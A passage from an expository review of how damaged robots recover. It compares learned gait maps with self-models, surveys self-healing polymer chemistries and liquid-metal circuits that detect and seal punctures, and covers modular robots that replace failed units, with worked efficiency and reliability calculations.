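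The gait map has a clearer advantage in that it needs less computing after the damage. Building the map takes two weeks of simulation, but only once for each robot design and before the robot is deployed. Between trials, the program needs about 15,000 arithmetic operations, which a smartphone can do in a second or two. A robot that builds a self-model has to run its simulations after it is damaged, and then search for a gait as well.

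That speed comes with more physical risk. A robot with an accurate self-model can reject a gait that makes its simulated body fall over, but a robot that learns by trial and error has to actually fall. Cully and colleagues compared the variants of their method in simulation partly because the real robot would have repeatedly worn out or broken. In Zhang's study, nearly half of the trial gaits strained the body more than the original gait did. Zhang considered a rule that accepts a new gait only if it adds no strain, which kept about half of the average gain. However, the rule applies only to the final choice, after the body has gone through the trials.

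The two routes also fail on different kinds of damage. A slipping motor can mislead a program that models only shortened legs, but not one that measures only speed. The gait map can handle damage that nobody thought of, provided some stored gait still works. If none does, as in the two hard cases with the arm, a self-model would be more useful because the robot could use it to plan a movement from scratch. A self-model can also show a mechanic which part to replace, whereas the gait map provides only a way of walking.

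All of this compensates for damage without repairing it. Cully's robot can learn to walk with five legs, but it does not get the sixth back. The makeshift repair in the table gives some idea of what restoring the structure would add. With the tip of one leg patched up, the robot found a gait of 0.30 metres a second in three or four trials, close to the intact robot's 0.32 and faster than its typical speed in any of the damaged conditions.

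## Closing cuts in soft polymer bodies

A person had to patch the leg of Cully's robot, but a soft robot's material can do part of the repair. Soft robots are made of rubbery polymers, which sharp objects cut easily. Chemists can design some of these polymers so that the two sides of a cut rejoin.

A rubber is a network of long chain molecules joined at points called crosslinks. A blade breaks bonds along its path. In an ordinary rubber the crosslinks are permanent, so the two faces of a cut stay separate even if someone holds them together for a week. For a cut to heal, the faces must touch closely enough for molecules on one side to reach molecules on the other, and the chains near the surface must be able to move until they reach a place where they can bond. Bonds then have to form across the cut. The joint gets stronger as more bonds form, which takes anything from a second to several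 days.

One way to provide the bonds is to store glue in the material. *SoftSAR*, a survey of soft robots that assist people socially, describes outer shells containing tiny capsules. A scratch breaks the capsules and releases a healing agent such as dicyclopentadiene, which hardens in the crack. Because the agent is liquid, it can fill a crack whose faces don't match. But each capsule can empty only once, so little or no glue is left for a second cut in the same place. The method also suits hard plastics better than soft ones. According to *Toward Autonomous Self‐Healing in Soft Robotics*, most materials of this kind have a stiffness above 100 megapascals (MPa), whereas most soft robots need between 0.1 and 10 MPa. Stiffness here means Young's modulus, the pull per unit area divided by the fraction by which the material stretches.

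Most self-healing soft robots therefore use reversible bonds, which can break and form again. Healing uses nothing up, so in theory the same spot can heal any number of times.

### The main reversible bonds

Furan and maleimide, two small ring-shaped groups, bond to each other in the Diels–Alder reaction. Heating separates the pair, and cooling lets it form again. In *Fast Self-Healing at Room Temperature in Diels–Alder Elastomers*, Safaei, Brancart and colleagues (2023) studied rubbers made of long flexible chains that carry furans, joined by short linkers with a maleimide at each end. A cut mostly breaks the furan–maleimide bonds, because they are the weakest covalent bonds in the network (the strong kind, in which atoms share electrons). This leaves both cut faces covered with unpaired groups ready to react.

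In simplified form, the number of pairs changes at the rate

d[*DA*]/d*t* = *k*₁[*M*][*F*] − *k*₂[*DA*],

where [*M*], [*F*] and [*DA*] are the concentrations of free maleimide, free furan and joined pairs. At room temperature *k*₂ is so small that almost every maleimide has a partner. Heat speeds up both reactions but favours separation, so more groups become free to find new partners. Above a certain temperature, which was 80 °C for one of the rubbers and 112 °C for another, so many pairs are open that the solid turns into a thick liquid. A robot at that temperature would lose its shape. At about 150 °C the maleimides start to react with one another, which permanently reduces the material's ability to heal.

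Most published procedures for Diels–Alder polymers use 80 to 130 °C. The equation suggests that adding more furan than the maleimides can use would avoid the need for heat, because a maleimide freed by a cut soon finds a furan to bond with. Safaei and colleagues compared a rubber that had two furans for every maleimide with one that had about 3.3. At 25 °C, the first recovered fully in 12 hours and the second in five. The second recovered faster partly because it had fewer crosslinks, which left its chains freer to move. But the unpaired furans also leave loose chain ends, which made the second rubber softer, less tough and more sluggish, so an actuator made from it would respond more slowly and waste more energy.

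A hydrogen bond forms when an oxygen or nitrogen atom on one polymer chain attracts a hydrogen atom on another. These bonds are much weaker than covalent ones, and at room temperature they constantly break and re-form. *Self‐Healing and Reprocessable Soft Robots Using 3D Digital Light Printing* describes a material by Wang and colleagues that has many of these bonds between polyurethane and sheets of graphene. A strip cut in half regained 89 per cent of its tensile strength in 12 hours at room temperature. Mild heat can make healing much faster. The review *Bioinspired underwater soft robots* (2025) reports that a synthetic protein modelled on squid suckers repaired cuts and punctures within one second at 50 °C.

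In metal–ligand bonds, a metal ion holds groups on neighbouring chains together. These bonds take little energy to break, so they too can often heal at or near room temperature. For the same reason, rubbers that rely on either of these weaker bonds tend to be less strong. Some of these rubbers creep, stretching slowly and permanently under a steady load, and some stick to themselves when two parts of the body touch.

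A disulfide bond joins two sulphur atoms, and two such bonds can swap partners. Safaei and colleagues class this as an associative exchange, in which a new bond forms as the old one breaks. The network can therefore rearrange without losing crosslinks, as a hot Diels–Alder network does. Heat or light usually drives the exchange, although some disulfides swap at room temperature. *Bioinspired soft robotics* (2023), another review, gives 50 to 100 °C and one to 72 hours as the usual ranges for heat-driven healing in general. Disulfides are covalent, so they can make a tougher rubber than hydrogen bonds alone. *Mechanochemical and machine-intelligent design of programmable materials* describes soft actuators that combine the two, and disulfide actuators that change shape when light warms them. The designer of a light-warmed actuator may have to keep its healing temperature separate from its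 working temperature, or the bonds could rearrange whenever it moves.

Across all these chemistries, ease of healing trades off against stiffness. A polymer heals at room temperature if its bonds open easily and its chains move freely, and both properties make it soft. According to *Toward Autonomous Self‐Healing in Soft Robotics*, polymers that heal at room temperature usually have a stiffness below 1 MPa. Stiffer polymers, which can exert more force, generally need heat or another trigger to heal.

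However, the type of bond does not by itself determine whether a polymer needs heat to heal. Researchers long classed Diels–Alder polymers as needing heat, until changes to the network let them heal without it. Chen and colleagues made a gelatin-based gripper with hydrogen and metal–ligand bonds, which are weaker than Diels–Alder bonds, yet the material took five hours at 85 °C to regain about 86 per cent of its breaking stress.

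Ultraviolet light can heal a polymer in 30 seconds with an efficiency of about 100 per cent, according to *Bioinspired soft robotics*. But *Self-Healing Materials-Based Electronic Skin* reports that polymers that heal by light can repair only damage less than 0.2 millimetres deep. That might be enough for a scratch, but a cut through the wall of a gripper is usually deeper.

### What healing efficiency leaves out

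Healing efficiency is a property measured after healing divided by its value before damage. Safaei and colleagues start from a stricter formula,

efficiency = (healed − damaged) / (initial − damaged),

which gives credit only for what healing added. For a strip cut in half, the damaged value is zero and the two definitions agree. They differ for a partial cut. Suppose a strip can hold 10 newtons, a notch reduces this to 6, and healing brings it back to 8. The simple ratio is 80 per cent, but only half of the lost strength has returned.

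The choice of property matters even more. Safaei and colleagues cut a strip of Diels–Alder rubber in half, put the faces together and pulled it after five minutes at 25 °C. Its stiffness was nearly 100 per cent of the original. But it broke when stretched by 79 per cent, whereas the uncut rubber could stretch by about 240 per cent, so its efficiency for stretch was

79 / 240 = 0.33, or 33 per cent.

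The stiffness figure is high because the researchers measured stiffness over the first 15 per cent of stretch, which even a weak joint can survive. The efficiency for toughness, the energy that the strip absorbs before it breaks, must be lower still, and is about 0.33 squared, or 11 per cent, if the force rises roughly in proportion to the stretch. After 24 hours all the properties had recovered, and the strip broke somewhere other than the scar.

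*Bioinspired soft robotics* defines healing efficiency by stiffness alone, and by that definition the strip was almost completely healed after five minutes. Recovered strength is more informative, because measuring it at least requires breaking the joint, but it can differ from recovered stretch. Chen's gelatin material recovered slightly more of its breaking stretch than of its breaking stress, and in other materials the gap could be large in either direction.

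Tests of strength and stretch pull a specimen once, but a gripper bends thousands of times. *Development of Self‐Healing Composite Hydrogel Based on Gelatin and Glycerol* includes one of the few tests of repeated movement. The researchers stretched 20 specimens of their best-healing gel 50 times each, and all survived. They then cut every specimen through, let it heal for 24 hours and repeated the test, and only 15 survived. Some of the five failures may have come from wear, since the specimens had already been stretched 50 times before they were cut. Still, a quarter of the healed specimens failed within 50 stretches, which is not many for a robot.

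Efficiency can also mislead when people compare materials, because a weak rubber has less strength to regain. Among the rubbers Safaei and colleagues tested, those with more crosslinks had lower efficiencies early on, but their healed joints could bear more stress. If a robot needs to lift something an hour after it is damaged, the stress the healed joint can bear matters more than the efficiency.

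### Grippers, hands and muscles

In 2017, Seppe Terryn and colleagues in Brussels described a soft gripper, a soft hand and artificial muscles, all driven by air pressure and made of Diels–Alder rubber that needed heat to heal. *Room Temperature Self-Healing in Soft Pneumatic Robotics* (Terryn, Roels and colleagues, 2020) described a hand that could recover at room temperature, even after being cut in half.

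The table compares these with later robots. *Soft Self‐Healing Robot Driven by New Micro Two‐Way Shape Memory Alloy Spring* gives the details of the 2017 actuators. The swimmer and the gelatin gripper are Wang and Chen's, and the last two robots appear in *Toward Autonomous Self‐Healing in Soft Robotics*.

| Robot | Damage | Healing conditions | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-driven actuators (2017) | Burst by pressure, or a deep cut 4.4 mm long | 30 hours at up to 70 °C | Full |
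| Air-driven hand (2020) | Several kinds, including a cut right through | Room temperature | Performance recovered |
| Fish-shaped swimmer | Cut | 12 hours at room temperature | Swims again |
| Gelatin gripper | Repeated cuts right through a finger | 5 hours at 85 °C for a sample of the material | Bending and grip almost full |
| Bending actuator with metal wires | Cracks millimetres wide, several times | Heat from the wires | Function mostly recovered |
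| Crawler with air muscles | Gap of up to 1.6 mm | Muscles hold the gap closed | Function mostly recovered |

The last column is hard to compare across rows because each team chose its own measure. A gripper that bends as far as before may still grip less firmly, and a hand may pass its test well before its joint can take a full load. The room-temperature rubber that Terryn's group used reduced the force that a gripper could exert.

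These repairs no longer need a specialist. *An Interdisciplinary Tutorial* gives instructions for making a self-healing finger, which its developers tested in a workshop with 20 doctoral students. The finger bent again after it was cut in two and rejoined. Softer gels can rejoin faster. In *A Biocompatible and Self-Healable 3D-Printed Bidirectional Hydrogel Actuator with Needle Injectability*, the two halves of a cut actuator held together after 20 minutes of contact, though the healed actuator bent slightly less than an intact one.

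A rubber from the National University of Singapore heals well under water, which is unusual because water normally gets between the faces of a cut. New Atlas' *Magnetoelectric underwater skin senses damage, repairs itself* reports a healing efficiency of about 82 per cent after seven days in air with mild heating, and almost 100 per cent after ten days under water. The underwater samples had three more days to heal, so the difference does not necessarily mean that water helps.

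Some artificial muscles described as self-healing heal damage other than cuts in the body. The HASEL actuators in *Self-Healing Robot Muscles* recover after an electrical discharge breaks through their insulation. In *Reprogrammable artificial muscle can change its shape, recover from damage*, The Brighter Side of News describes a muscle whose electrode heals.

### Why some cuts stay open

In most of these demonstrations, people did the hardest part, which was bringing the cut faces together. Safaei and colleagues joined the faces by hand within seconds of cutting. They also cut and healed large sheets before slicing them into test strips, so that a badly matched edge would not weaken the result. The Singapore rubber closed small punctures by itself, but the researchers had to press the faces of larger cuts together.

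Speed matters because the reactive groups on an open face bond with neighbours on their own side, and after a while too few remain to bridge the cut within a day. Heating a Diels–Alder rubber can reverse this by breaking those bonds and freeing the groups. A robot that heals at room temperature may therefore still need heat if nobody finds the cut in time.

If the faces of a cut are misaligned when they meet, a polymer that heals at room temperature immediately starts bonding in the wrong position. *Toward Autonomous Self‐Healing in Soft Robotics* counts this as an advantage of polymers that need a trigger, such as heat, because they leave time to clean and align the cut before healing starts. But heating can make the rubber shrink or swell, which may pull the faces apart again.

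Dirt in a cut keeps its faces from touching. According to the review, researchers underestimate this problem, and an air-driven robot could blow the dirt out with its own compressed air. *How Self-healing Materials Could Make Robots More Resilient* (Dam, 2026) describes a legged robot that cleans a break in its own metal joint. The robot's tendon contains an alloy that melts at 47 °C. Oxide forms on the broken surfaces and weakens the repair, so the robot moves to slosh the molten metal, which breaks up the oxide. After the tendon had broken in a hard landing and healed, the robot did 13 squats without breaking it again. The healed joint could hold tens of kilograms, which would be difficult for a soft rubber.

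Small punctures often close because the rubber around them springs back. A wide cut may not, especially if gravity or the robot's own movement pulls it open. The bending actuator in the table has metal wires that contract when a current heats them, which pulls the cut shut and warms the rubber. The crawler closes cuts with the same muscles it uses to move, and can also shift its position so that its weight helps close a lengthwise cut. Both depend on parts that the same cut could sever. Detecting the damage and starting a repair without help is a separate problem.

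Replacing missing material is harder, because a synthetic polymer cannot grow as living tissue can. The crawler closed a gap where researchers had removed material, but only by drawing the sides together, which leaves the body slightly smaller or distorted. White and colleagues filled holes up to 35 millimetres across by pumping in two liquids that harden when they mix. The repaired material regained about 62 per cent of its original performance in an impact test. However, the method works only once, and only where the designer has put channels for the liquids.

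When a cut heals through reversible bonds, it reconnects chains that a chemist made earlier and adds hardly any new material. Matsuda and colleagues came closer to growth with a gel that combines a brittle network and a soft one. When the brittle network breaks, its broken chains react with small molecules from outside to build new network, and the gel becomes larger and stronger. The gel takes in raw materials as a bacterium does, but the brittle network that starts its growth came from a laboratory.

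## Restoring circuits and skins, and starting the repair without help

A soft gripper can be airtight again after a cut and still not move, because the blade may also have cut the wire that powers it or a sensor its controller needs. The ends of a copper wire do not rejoin when the rubber around them heals. Engineers can make the rubber conduct by mixing in carbon or silver particles, but *Toward Autonomous Self‐Healing in Soft Robotics* notes that carbon fillers make it stiffer and that such mixtures usually need heat or another trigger to heal. According to *Toward Skin-like Sensors*, a review of conductive gels, the network of particles also tends to break when the material stretches far. A liquid conductor avoids these problems because it can flow back together.

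### Wires of liquid metal

Markvicka, Bartlett and Majidi (2018) made a silicone rubber that is half liquid metal by volume. The metal, an alloy of gallium and indium, is liquid at room temperature. Stirring it into uncured silicone breaks it into droplets about 50 micrometres across, and the silicone then sets around them. The sheet insulates at first because rubber separates the droplets and each has a thin oxide skin. A plotter draws a wire by pressing a stylus along the sheet. The pressure bursts the droplets underneath, and their metal merges into a continuous path about half a millimetre wide. The droplets on either side stay whole, so the rest of the sheet still insulates.

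A blade has much the same effect as the stylus. It severs the path but also bursts the droplets along the cut, and their metal forms a new path around the damage. The new path forms during the cutting, so the current never stops. In one demonstration, a digital counter kept running while the researchers cut, tore and removed parts of the sheet that carried its power and data.

An undamaged path 45 millimetres long had a resistance of 1.51 ohms. In a separate test, four razor cuts raised a path's resistance by less than one ohm, and punching three holes lowered it. The geometry explains the difference. Suppose the new metal conducts as well per millimetre as the old, about 0.034 ohms. A round hole 10 millimetres across removes 10 millimetres of path, or 0.34 ohms. Its rim provides two half-circles, each 15.7 millimetres long, and since they share the current, together they have the resistance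 of a single path half that length:

15.7 / 2 × 0.034 = 0.27 ohms.

The resistance therefore falls slightly. A straight 10-millimetre cut across the middle of the path removes almost no metal, but the current now has to go around either end. Each detour is 10 millimetres long, and together they add about 0.17 ohms.

The researchers also used the sheet as wiring in a four-legged soft robot, whose legs bend when a current heats the metal wires inside them. They punched out more than half the width of a power line while the robot was walking, and its gait did not visibly change. A rise in resistance of about five ohms would have stopped the leg, because the current would have heated the damaged spot instead. The robot drew its power through a cable.

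The hole in the rubber remained, however. Physics World's *Self-healing composite could make resilient robot skin* quotes Carmel Majidi, one of the developers, as saying the material "cannot repair itself mechanically after damage". Later materials can repair themselves both electrically and mechanically, with some help. Scientific American's *New Material Is Squishy, Conductive and Self-Healing* describes a liquid-metal gel, demonstrated in a snail-like robot, that quickly re-forms if the torn edges touch. *Self-healing liquid metal composite for reconfigurable and recyclable soft electronics* (2021) presents a composite whose circuits people can redraw and eventually recycle.

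In the walking robot, the material rerouted the current wherever the punch landed, without anything detecting the hole or choosing a response. This makes the wiring very dependable, but a robot that needs to stop moving or heat a cut must first detect the cut.

### Finding the cut

Damage detection is useful even when a polymer heals at room temperature, because the robot should keep the cut closed and unloaded while it heals. *Toward Autonomous Self‐Healing in Soft Robotics* divides self-healing into detecting the damage, cleaning it, closing it, healing the material and checking the result. Knowing where the damage is helps the robot decide when to repair it. A cut on a stretched side needs immediate attention because it may grow, but one on a compressed side can sometimes wait until the robot has finished its work. The robot can also heat only the damaged spot, and a puncture needs much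 less heat than a body cut in half.

The review compares several kinds of damage sensor:

| Sensor | Sign of damage | Does it locate the damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Several conducting lines in a skin | A line breaks and its resistance jumps | Yes, by which line broke |
| Liquid-metal droplets between lines | Two lines become connected | Yes, by which lines connect |
| Electrical measurements across a whole skin | An area of higher impedance | Yes, on a continuous map |
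| Air chambers in a skin | Pressure drops suddenly | Yes, from the delay between pressure peaks |
| Light guide | The light intensity changes | No |
| Molecules that change colour under stress | A camera sees the colour | Yes |
| The robot's own performance | Movement or suction weakens | No |

Most electrical sensors of this kind detect damage by being damaged themselves, so they must heal before they can detect another cut. Georgopoulou, Bosman and colleagues embedded self-healing sensor fibres in a self-healing rubber (*Supramolecular Self-Healing Sensor Fiber Composites for Damage Detection in Piezoresistive Electronic Skin*, 2021). The fibres' resistance changes when they stretch or break, and the composite could stretch to up to twice its length before breaking. According to the review, making the sensor and the body with the same reversible chemistry also helps keep them from peeling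 apart.

The light guide in the table comes from Bai and colleagues at Cornell University. A detector measures the light that comes through a soft fibre, and damage to the fibre changes the reading. The sensor can detect damage repeatedly, but a single intensity reading does not show where along the fibre the damage is. *Soft Self-Healing Fluidic Tactile Sensors with Damage Detection and Localization Abilities* describes a fast-healing rubber with a fluid-based sensing system that can also locate damage. Both designs can sense damage and heal without a person, but bringing the sides of a wide cut together is a separate task.

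### One complete cycle

The most complete electrical example is an artificial muscle from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, described in *Intelligent Self-Healing Artificial Muscle* (Krings, McManigal and Markvicka, 2025). It uses the liquid-metal rubber to detect a puncture and then heat it. The muscle has three layers. The top layer is a stretchy silicone with chambers that fill with water, and the middle is a stiffer plastic rubber that melts when hot. The muscle bends when it fills because the top stretches and the middle does not. The bottom layer is a skin of liquid-metal droplets with four parallel conducting lines drawn in it.

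The researchers filled the muscle with dyed water and stabbed it with a knife. Water leaked out, and metal from burst droplets connected lines 2, 3 and 4, which had been separate. This connection signaled the damage, and the lines it joined showed where the damage was.

Next, the muscle was emptied and a current of 0.5 amperes ran between lines 2 and 3. The new path had a higher resistance than the lines, so most of the heating occurred at the puncture. The surface there exceeded 210 °C, and in about two minutes the middle layer melted and sealed the hole.

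The new path then had to be removed, because otherwise lines 2 and 3 would stay connected and could not signal another puncture between them. Raising the current broke the path. A strong current pushes metal atoms along a conductor, an effect called electromigration, and the heat makes the metal and the rubber expand by different amounts. Together these effects open a gap. Electromigration is usually a nuisance in small electronics. Schweber's *Electronic Sensing and Current Drive Self-Healing "Skin"* includes a comment from the project that this is the first time electromigration has been used to erase such traces.

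Finally, the muscle filled with water again and did not leak. A second rise in current, between lines 3 and 4, erased the remaining path and reset the whole skin.

Krings and colleagues do not report how much energy this took, or the resistance of the path in the muscle. The energy for heating is the current squared, times the resistance, times the duration. For each ohm of resistance, that gives

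0.5² × 120 = 30 joules.

If we assume the path had a resistance of 10 ohms, sealing the hole took 300 joules. A phone battery holds roughly 50,000 joules, so energy would probably not be the main obstacle, although this estimate leaves out the pump and the current that erased the paths.

The paper says that the process needs no manual intervention, which is true in the sense that nobody pressed the hole shut or brought a heater to it. But the paper does not describe a controller in the muscle that reads the lines, releases the water and sets the current, and in the tests of the skin alone a laboratory power supply provided the current. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Husker engineers advance work on intelligent, self-healing technology* says that the system can "autonomously initiate self-repair". The hardware seems well suited to this, since a simple program could detect a connection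 and switch on the current. The published demonstration shows that the muscle can supply the signal and the heat, but not whether a person or a program acted on the signal.

The final check is also not fully automatic, because the electrical reading returns to normal when the current breaks the path, even if the hole is still open. The evidence of a seal was that no dyed water came out. A robot could get similar evidence from a pressure sensor, and a soft gripper that holds objects by suction could check whether its vacuum had recovered.

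A robot by Tang and colleagues goes further, and the review singles it out for its high level of autonomy. It monitors how far its actuators move to detect both damage, which reduces movement, and recovery, which restores it. It seals large openings with a fluid that a built-in heater hardens. Monitoring movement checks the function the robot needs, but movement alone cannot show where the damage is.

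An electrical test can miss mechanical weakness even when the conductor itself has to heal, so a robot that tested only the current could put a weak joint back into use. *Toward Skin-like Sensors* describes a gel electrode in a small generator that produces electricity from contact between materials. After healing for twelve hours at 25 °C, the cut gel had recovered 72.5 per cent of its mechanical performance, while the generator's voltage and current were almost unchanged.

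### An electrode that melts and moves

Some artificial muscles have a sheet of rubber between two soft electrodes. A voltage pulls the electrodes towards each other, which makes the sheet thinner and wider. The shape of the electrodes determines which part of the sheet moves, and that shape is normally fixed when the muscle is made. A team at Seoul National University developed an electrode that can change shape afterwards (*Science Advances*, 2026).

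*A phase-transitional ferrofluid enables reconfigurable dielectric elastomer actuators with sustainable operation* (Moon, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the material as magnetic nanoparticles spread through gelatin. The gelatin is fluid when warm, so a magnet can pull the particles, and the liquid with them, into a new position. It sets as it cools and holds the new shape. If a blade cuts the electrode, warming it and applying a magnetic field rejoins the pieces.

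The same method helps when too high a voltage burns through the rubber sheet, leaving a spot that conducts and spoils the muscle. Closing the electrode cannot fix this, so the team moved the electrode to avoid the spot. This restored the muscle's movement but did not repair the sheet. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Healable Dielectric Elastomer Actuator With Premature Breakdown Warning Function*, try to prevent such burns by adding particles that light up as a warning before the rubber fails.

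In one arrangement, the Seoul muscle's area grew by about 169 per cent, and it stayed stable for 4,000 cycles, according to The Brighter Side of News. The electrode made better contact when it set directly on the rubber than when it was transferred from elsewhere. At the same electric field, the area grew by 41 per cent with the directly set electrode and 9.6 per cent with the transferred one. On dirty surfaces the figures were 21 and 5.9 per cent. The directly set electrode still did better there because it could flow into cleaner areas while it was fluid.

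News reports disagree about how well the electrode works after reuse. *Tomorrow's World Today* reports that the material performs at about 91 per cent of its original strength. *The Brighter Side of News* gives 91 per cent as the share of electrode material the team recovered from the device, and adds that the reused material performed close to its original level. The second account is more plausible because it reports recovery and performance as separate results. *Tomorrow's World Today* also calls the electrode a liquid metal, which does not fit the team's description of particles in gelatin.

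Jeong-Yun Sun, one of the project's leaders, calls the electrodes "living, programmable elements". They are programmable, but in these demonstrations the researchers chose the new shape and used the magnet to produce it. So far they have reshaped electrodes only in flat devices and simple bending muscles.

### False alarms, broken heaters and short circuits

A skin has to detect damage without mistaking ordinary contact for it. Pressing on an electrical sensor and cutting it can both make the resistance jump. Waiting to see whether the reading returns to normal may not distinguish them, because the rubber can spring back after a small cut and restore the reading too. According to the review, this problem is worse in sensors that cover a large area.

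The Nebraska skin reacts to pressures above about one megapascal, whether or not anything has pierced the muscle. A hard knock could therefore make the robot stop and melt part of a healthy layer. Markvicka and colleagues found that a one-millimetre rubber cover protected their circuits from 1,000 presses at 1.32 megapascals, about four times the highest pressure under a young adult's foot while walking. A similar cover should also reduce false alarms in a sensing skin, but it would hide some crushing damage.

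Missed damage is probably a greater danger. The Nebraska skin gives a signal only if the damage connects two lines, which were 17 millimetres apart in tests. A thin needle could pass between them and cause a leak undetected. Placing the lines closer together would help, but Markvicka and colleagues needed 2.5 millimetres between the centres of neighbouring lines to avoid connecting them by accident.

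A more basic weakness of heaters is that a cut right through one stops the current, so it cannot warm the material that would repair it. The Nebraska muscle largely avoids this because the damage creates the heater, but it still needs the lines on either side to deliver the current. The circuit breaks where its resistance is highest, so if a wound creates a wide, low-resistance path, raising the current might destroy a line instead of that path. Krings and colleagues recommend making the lines wide enough for the largest damage the designer expects. Widening a path from one drawn line to five raised the current needed to break it from about 1.5 to 3.5 amperes.

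The skin survived 12 rounds of damage and resetting, six with pressure and six with a knife. None of these rounds included sealing a hole in a muscle, and Krings and colleagues say they do not yet know how many full cycles the muscle can withstand.

Liquid conductors can also leak. This is less of a problem with gallium alloys, because the exposed metal forms an oxide skin within the cut that holds it in place. Liquids in open channels are harder to contain and, according to the review, can leak out or seep into the surrounding material.

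A short circuit can happen without any leak. In liquid-metal rubber, every cut creates a conductor along its edges, so a cut across two neighbouring wires joins them. The Nebraska skin uses this effect to detect damage, but in a robot's wiring it could connect the power supply to a data line. Designers can space the wires further apart or put them in separate layers. *Convergence of Soft Electronics and Artificial Intelligence*, a review of wearable devices, describes layered materials that realign themselves after damage, which reconnects the circuits and limits interference between them. Erasing an unwanted connection with a strong current, as in the Nebraska muscle, would be risky in ordinary wiring because the current would also pass through any connected components.

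## Replacing and rearranging modules

A self-healing polymer can rejoin a cut leg but can't replace a missing one. A modular robot can replace the leg if it has a spare module. In many designs, each module has its own motor and processor. In *Self-Configurable Machine*, Murata, Kurokawa and Kokaji point out that outside agencies usually design, produce and maintain conventional machines. The researchers wanted the machine to do some of that work itself.

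Toshio Fukuda's group in Japan began work in 1988 on what became CEBOT, a "cellular robotic system" of separate units that could join into larger bodies. *Self-Assembly and Self-Repair Method for a Distributed Mechanical System* (Tomita, Murata and colleagues, 1999) describes a version in which a hexagonal unit releases its neighbours, moves to a new position by itself and reconnects.

### Architectures and connectors

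In a lattice robot, the units occupy the cells of a regular grid, and the body changes shape when units move from cell to cell. In *Lattice-Based Modular Self-Reconfigurable Systems*, Tomita, Kurokawa and colleagues review a flat design with hexagonal cells (Fractum) and two designs with cubic cells. A chain robot has strings of jointed units, which can branch to form arms and legs. A truss robot consists of bars that join at their ends to make a frame. Tong, Hu and colleagues used one to study robots that take in parts from other machines. Some units can also drive around on their own before they join. ModLab's *SMORES* describes a University of Pennsylvania robot that can rearrange itself as a lattice, as a chain or by driving its units to new places.

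A "reconfigurable" robot can also be one that people rearrange. ModLab's *CKbot* describes a chain robot as "manually reconfigurable into any shape". If one of its modules fails, a person can quickly screw in another, which is easier than usual but still ordinary maintenance. Peck, Timmis and Tyrrell use "self-repair" to mean removing and replacing faulty modules in a way that lets the robot continue its task.

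The connector largely determines which of these a robot can do. Screws are strong and cheap, but a robot cannot easily undo them. Magnets and grippers can join and release without a person, though they add weight and often hold less firmly. Designers keep trying new connectors. *Robotic slugs with claws can fuse together to create one massive machine* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes TeCoBots, crawling robots almost two feet long that have claws and can combine into a larger machine.

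### The steps of a repair

The robot first has to find the faulty module. Modules usually exchange messages with their neighbours, so a module that stops responding is easy to notice. One that still responds but has a weak motor is harder to find.

Next, the robot has to detach the failed module without falling apart. If unit 3 fails in a straight line of five round units, numbered 1 to 5, and its neighbours let go, the robot splits in two. Two spares therefore have to crawl along the top of the line first, one from each end, until they meet and connect unit 2 to unit 4. The neighbours can then release the failed unit, and another unit has to drag it away because it cannot move.

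The robot now has to fill the gap. Neither of the two spares can swing into it without letting go of one side, which would break the only link between the two halves. A third spare has to reach the gap along the underside. Once it is in position, the first two can leave.

Finally, the controller has to account for the new body. If the replacement is identical and sits exactly where the old unit was, the controller may need only the new unit's address. If the robot has no spare and closes up the gap instead, the controller has to coordinate a body of a different shape.

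### Why planning gets hard

A computer can quickly check whether a single move would split the robot, but planning a whole repair is hard because there are so many possible sequences of moves. If ten units can each step in two directions, the robot has 20 possible moves at a time, and a repair of 12 moves could follow any of 20¹², or about 4 × 10¹⁵, sequences. A larger robot usually has more units that can move, and its repairs may take more moves because the spares have further to travel. A planner for a real robot also has to avoid collisions and avoid putting too much weight on the joints.

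Identical units make repair much easier because any spare can fill any gap. Designers can also give every unit the same simple rules instead of using a central plan. Tomita and colleagues, who worked in the same group as Satoshi Murata, tried this with Fractum. Each Fractum unit has six arms, three with electromagnets and three with permanent magnets. A unit can swing 60 degrees around its neighbour by switching the electromagnets.

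In the group's early method, each unit carries a short list of the connection patterns in the target form. For a triangle of ten units, the list describes a corner, an edge and the centre. A unit compares its connections with the list and moves at random if they don't match, more often if the mismatch is large. In simulation, the units formed the triangle in 97 per cent of runs. With 15 units, the success rate fell to 73 per cent, because rules about immediate neighbours contain little information about the overall shape.

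The later method, which Tomita and colleagues call nucleation, builds the body in layers. The units first choose one of themselves as a starting point. Once a layer is complete, the next one forms from unassigned units, which circulate around the edge until there is a place for them. A wrench-like shape of 75 units formed correctly in 979 of 1,000 simulated runs. In the failures, the units left a hole inside the structure early on and could not easily fill it later.

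The layers also make repair simple. When a unit gets no answer from a neighbour, it treats the neighbour as missing and sends out a signal giving the layer at which that neighbour joined. Every unit that joined later gives up its place, and the body grows again from the earlier stage. In one simulation, the wrench had ten spares. Three units disappeared from one side, then six from the other while the first signal was still spreading. The robot went back to stage 19 and rebuilt the full shape. The method is wasteful because healthy units lose their places too, but no unit has to plan the whole repair.

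The 75-unit repair was only simulated, and the simulation covered only missing units. It assumed that all the others worked and stayed connected. A unit that fails in place must also be removed, and Tomita and colleagues expected units that behave wrongly to be much harder to deal with. The group had already confirmed in hardware that units could swing, carry one another and exchange messages. *An Experimental Study on a Self-repairing Modular Machine* (Yoshida, Murata and colleagues, 1999) continued the physical experiments with a two-dimensional machine of this kind.

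Tomita and colleagues compare the shared plan in each unit to DNA, but note the critical difference that mechanical units cannot divide, so designers have to supply enough of them at the start. Like the car factory with its bought-in welding arms, the robot depends on parts made elsewhere, except that its replacements are already on site.

### How much spares help

A robot made of many modules has many parts that can fail. Suppose it has 100 modules, needs all of them, and each has a probability of 0.01 of failing during a job. The probability that none fails is

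0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366,

so the robot finishes the job only 36.6 per cent of the time. With two spares, it can also survive one or two failures. The probability of exactly one is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹ = 0.370. For exactly two, there are 4,950 possible pairs of modules, which gives 4,950 × 0.01² × 0.99⁹⁸ = 0.185. The total is

0.366 + 0.370 + 0.185 = 0.921,

or about 92 per cent. This treats the spares as certain to work. If they can fail as often as the other modules, the answer is 91.7 per cent.

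The calculation also assumes that the robot always detects the fault and completes the replacement. The last column of the table shows what happens if only nine in ten replacements succeed.

| Spares | Every replacement succeeds | Nine in ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 69.9% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 84.9% |
| 3 | 98.2% | 89.3% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90.5% |

After the first few spares, better detection and docking are worth more than extra modules.

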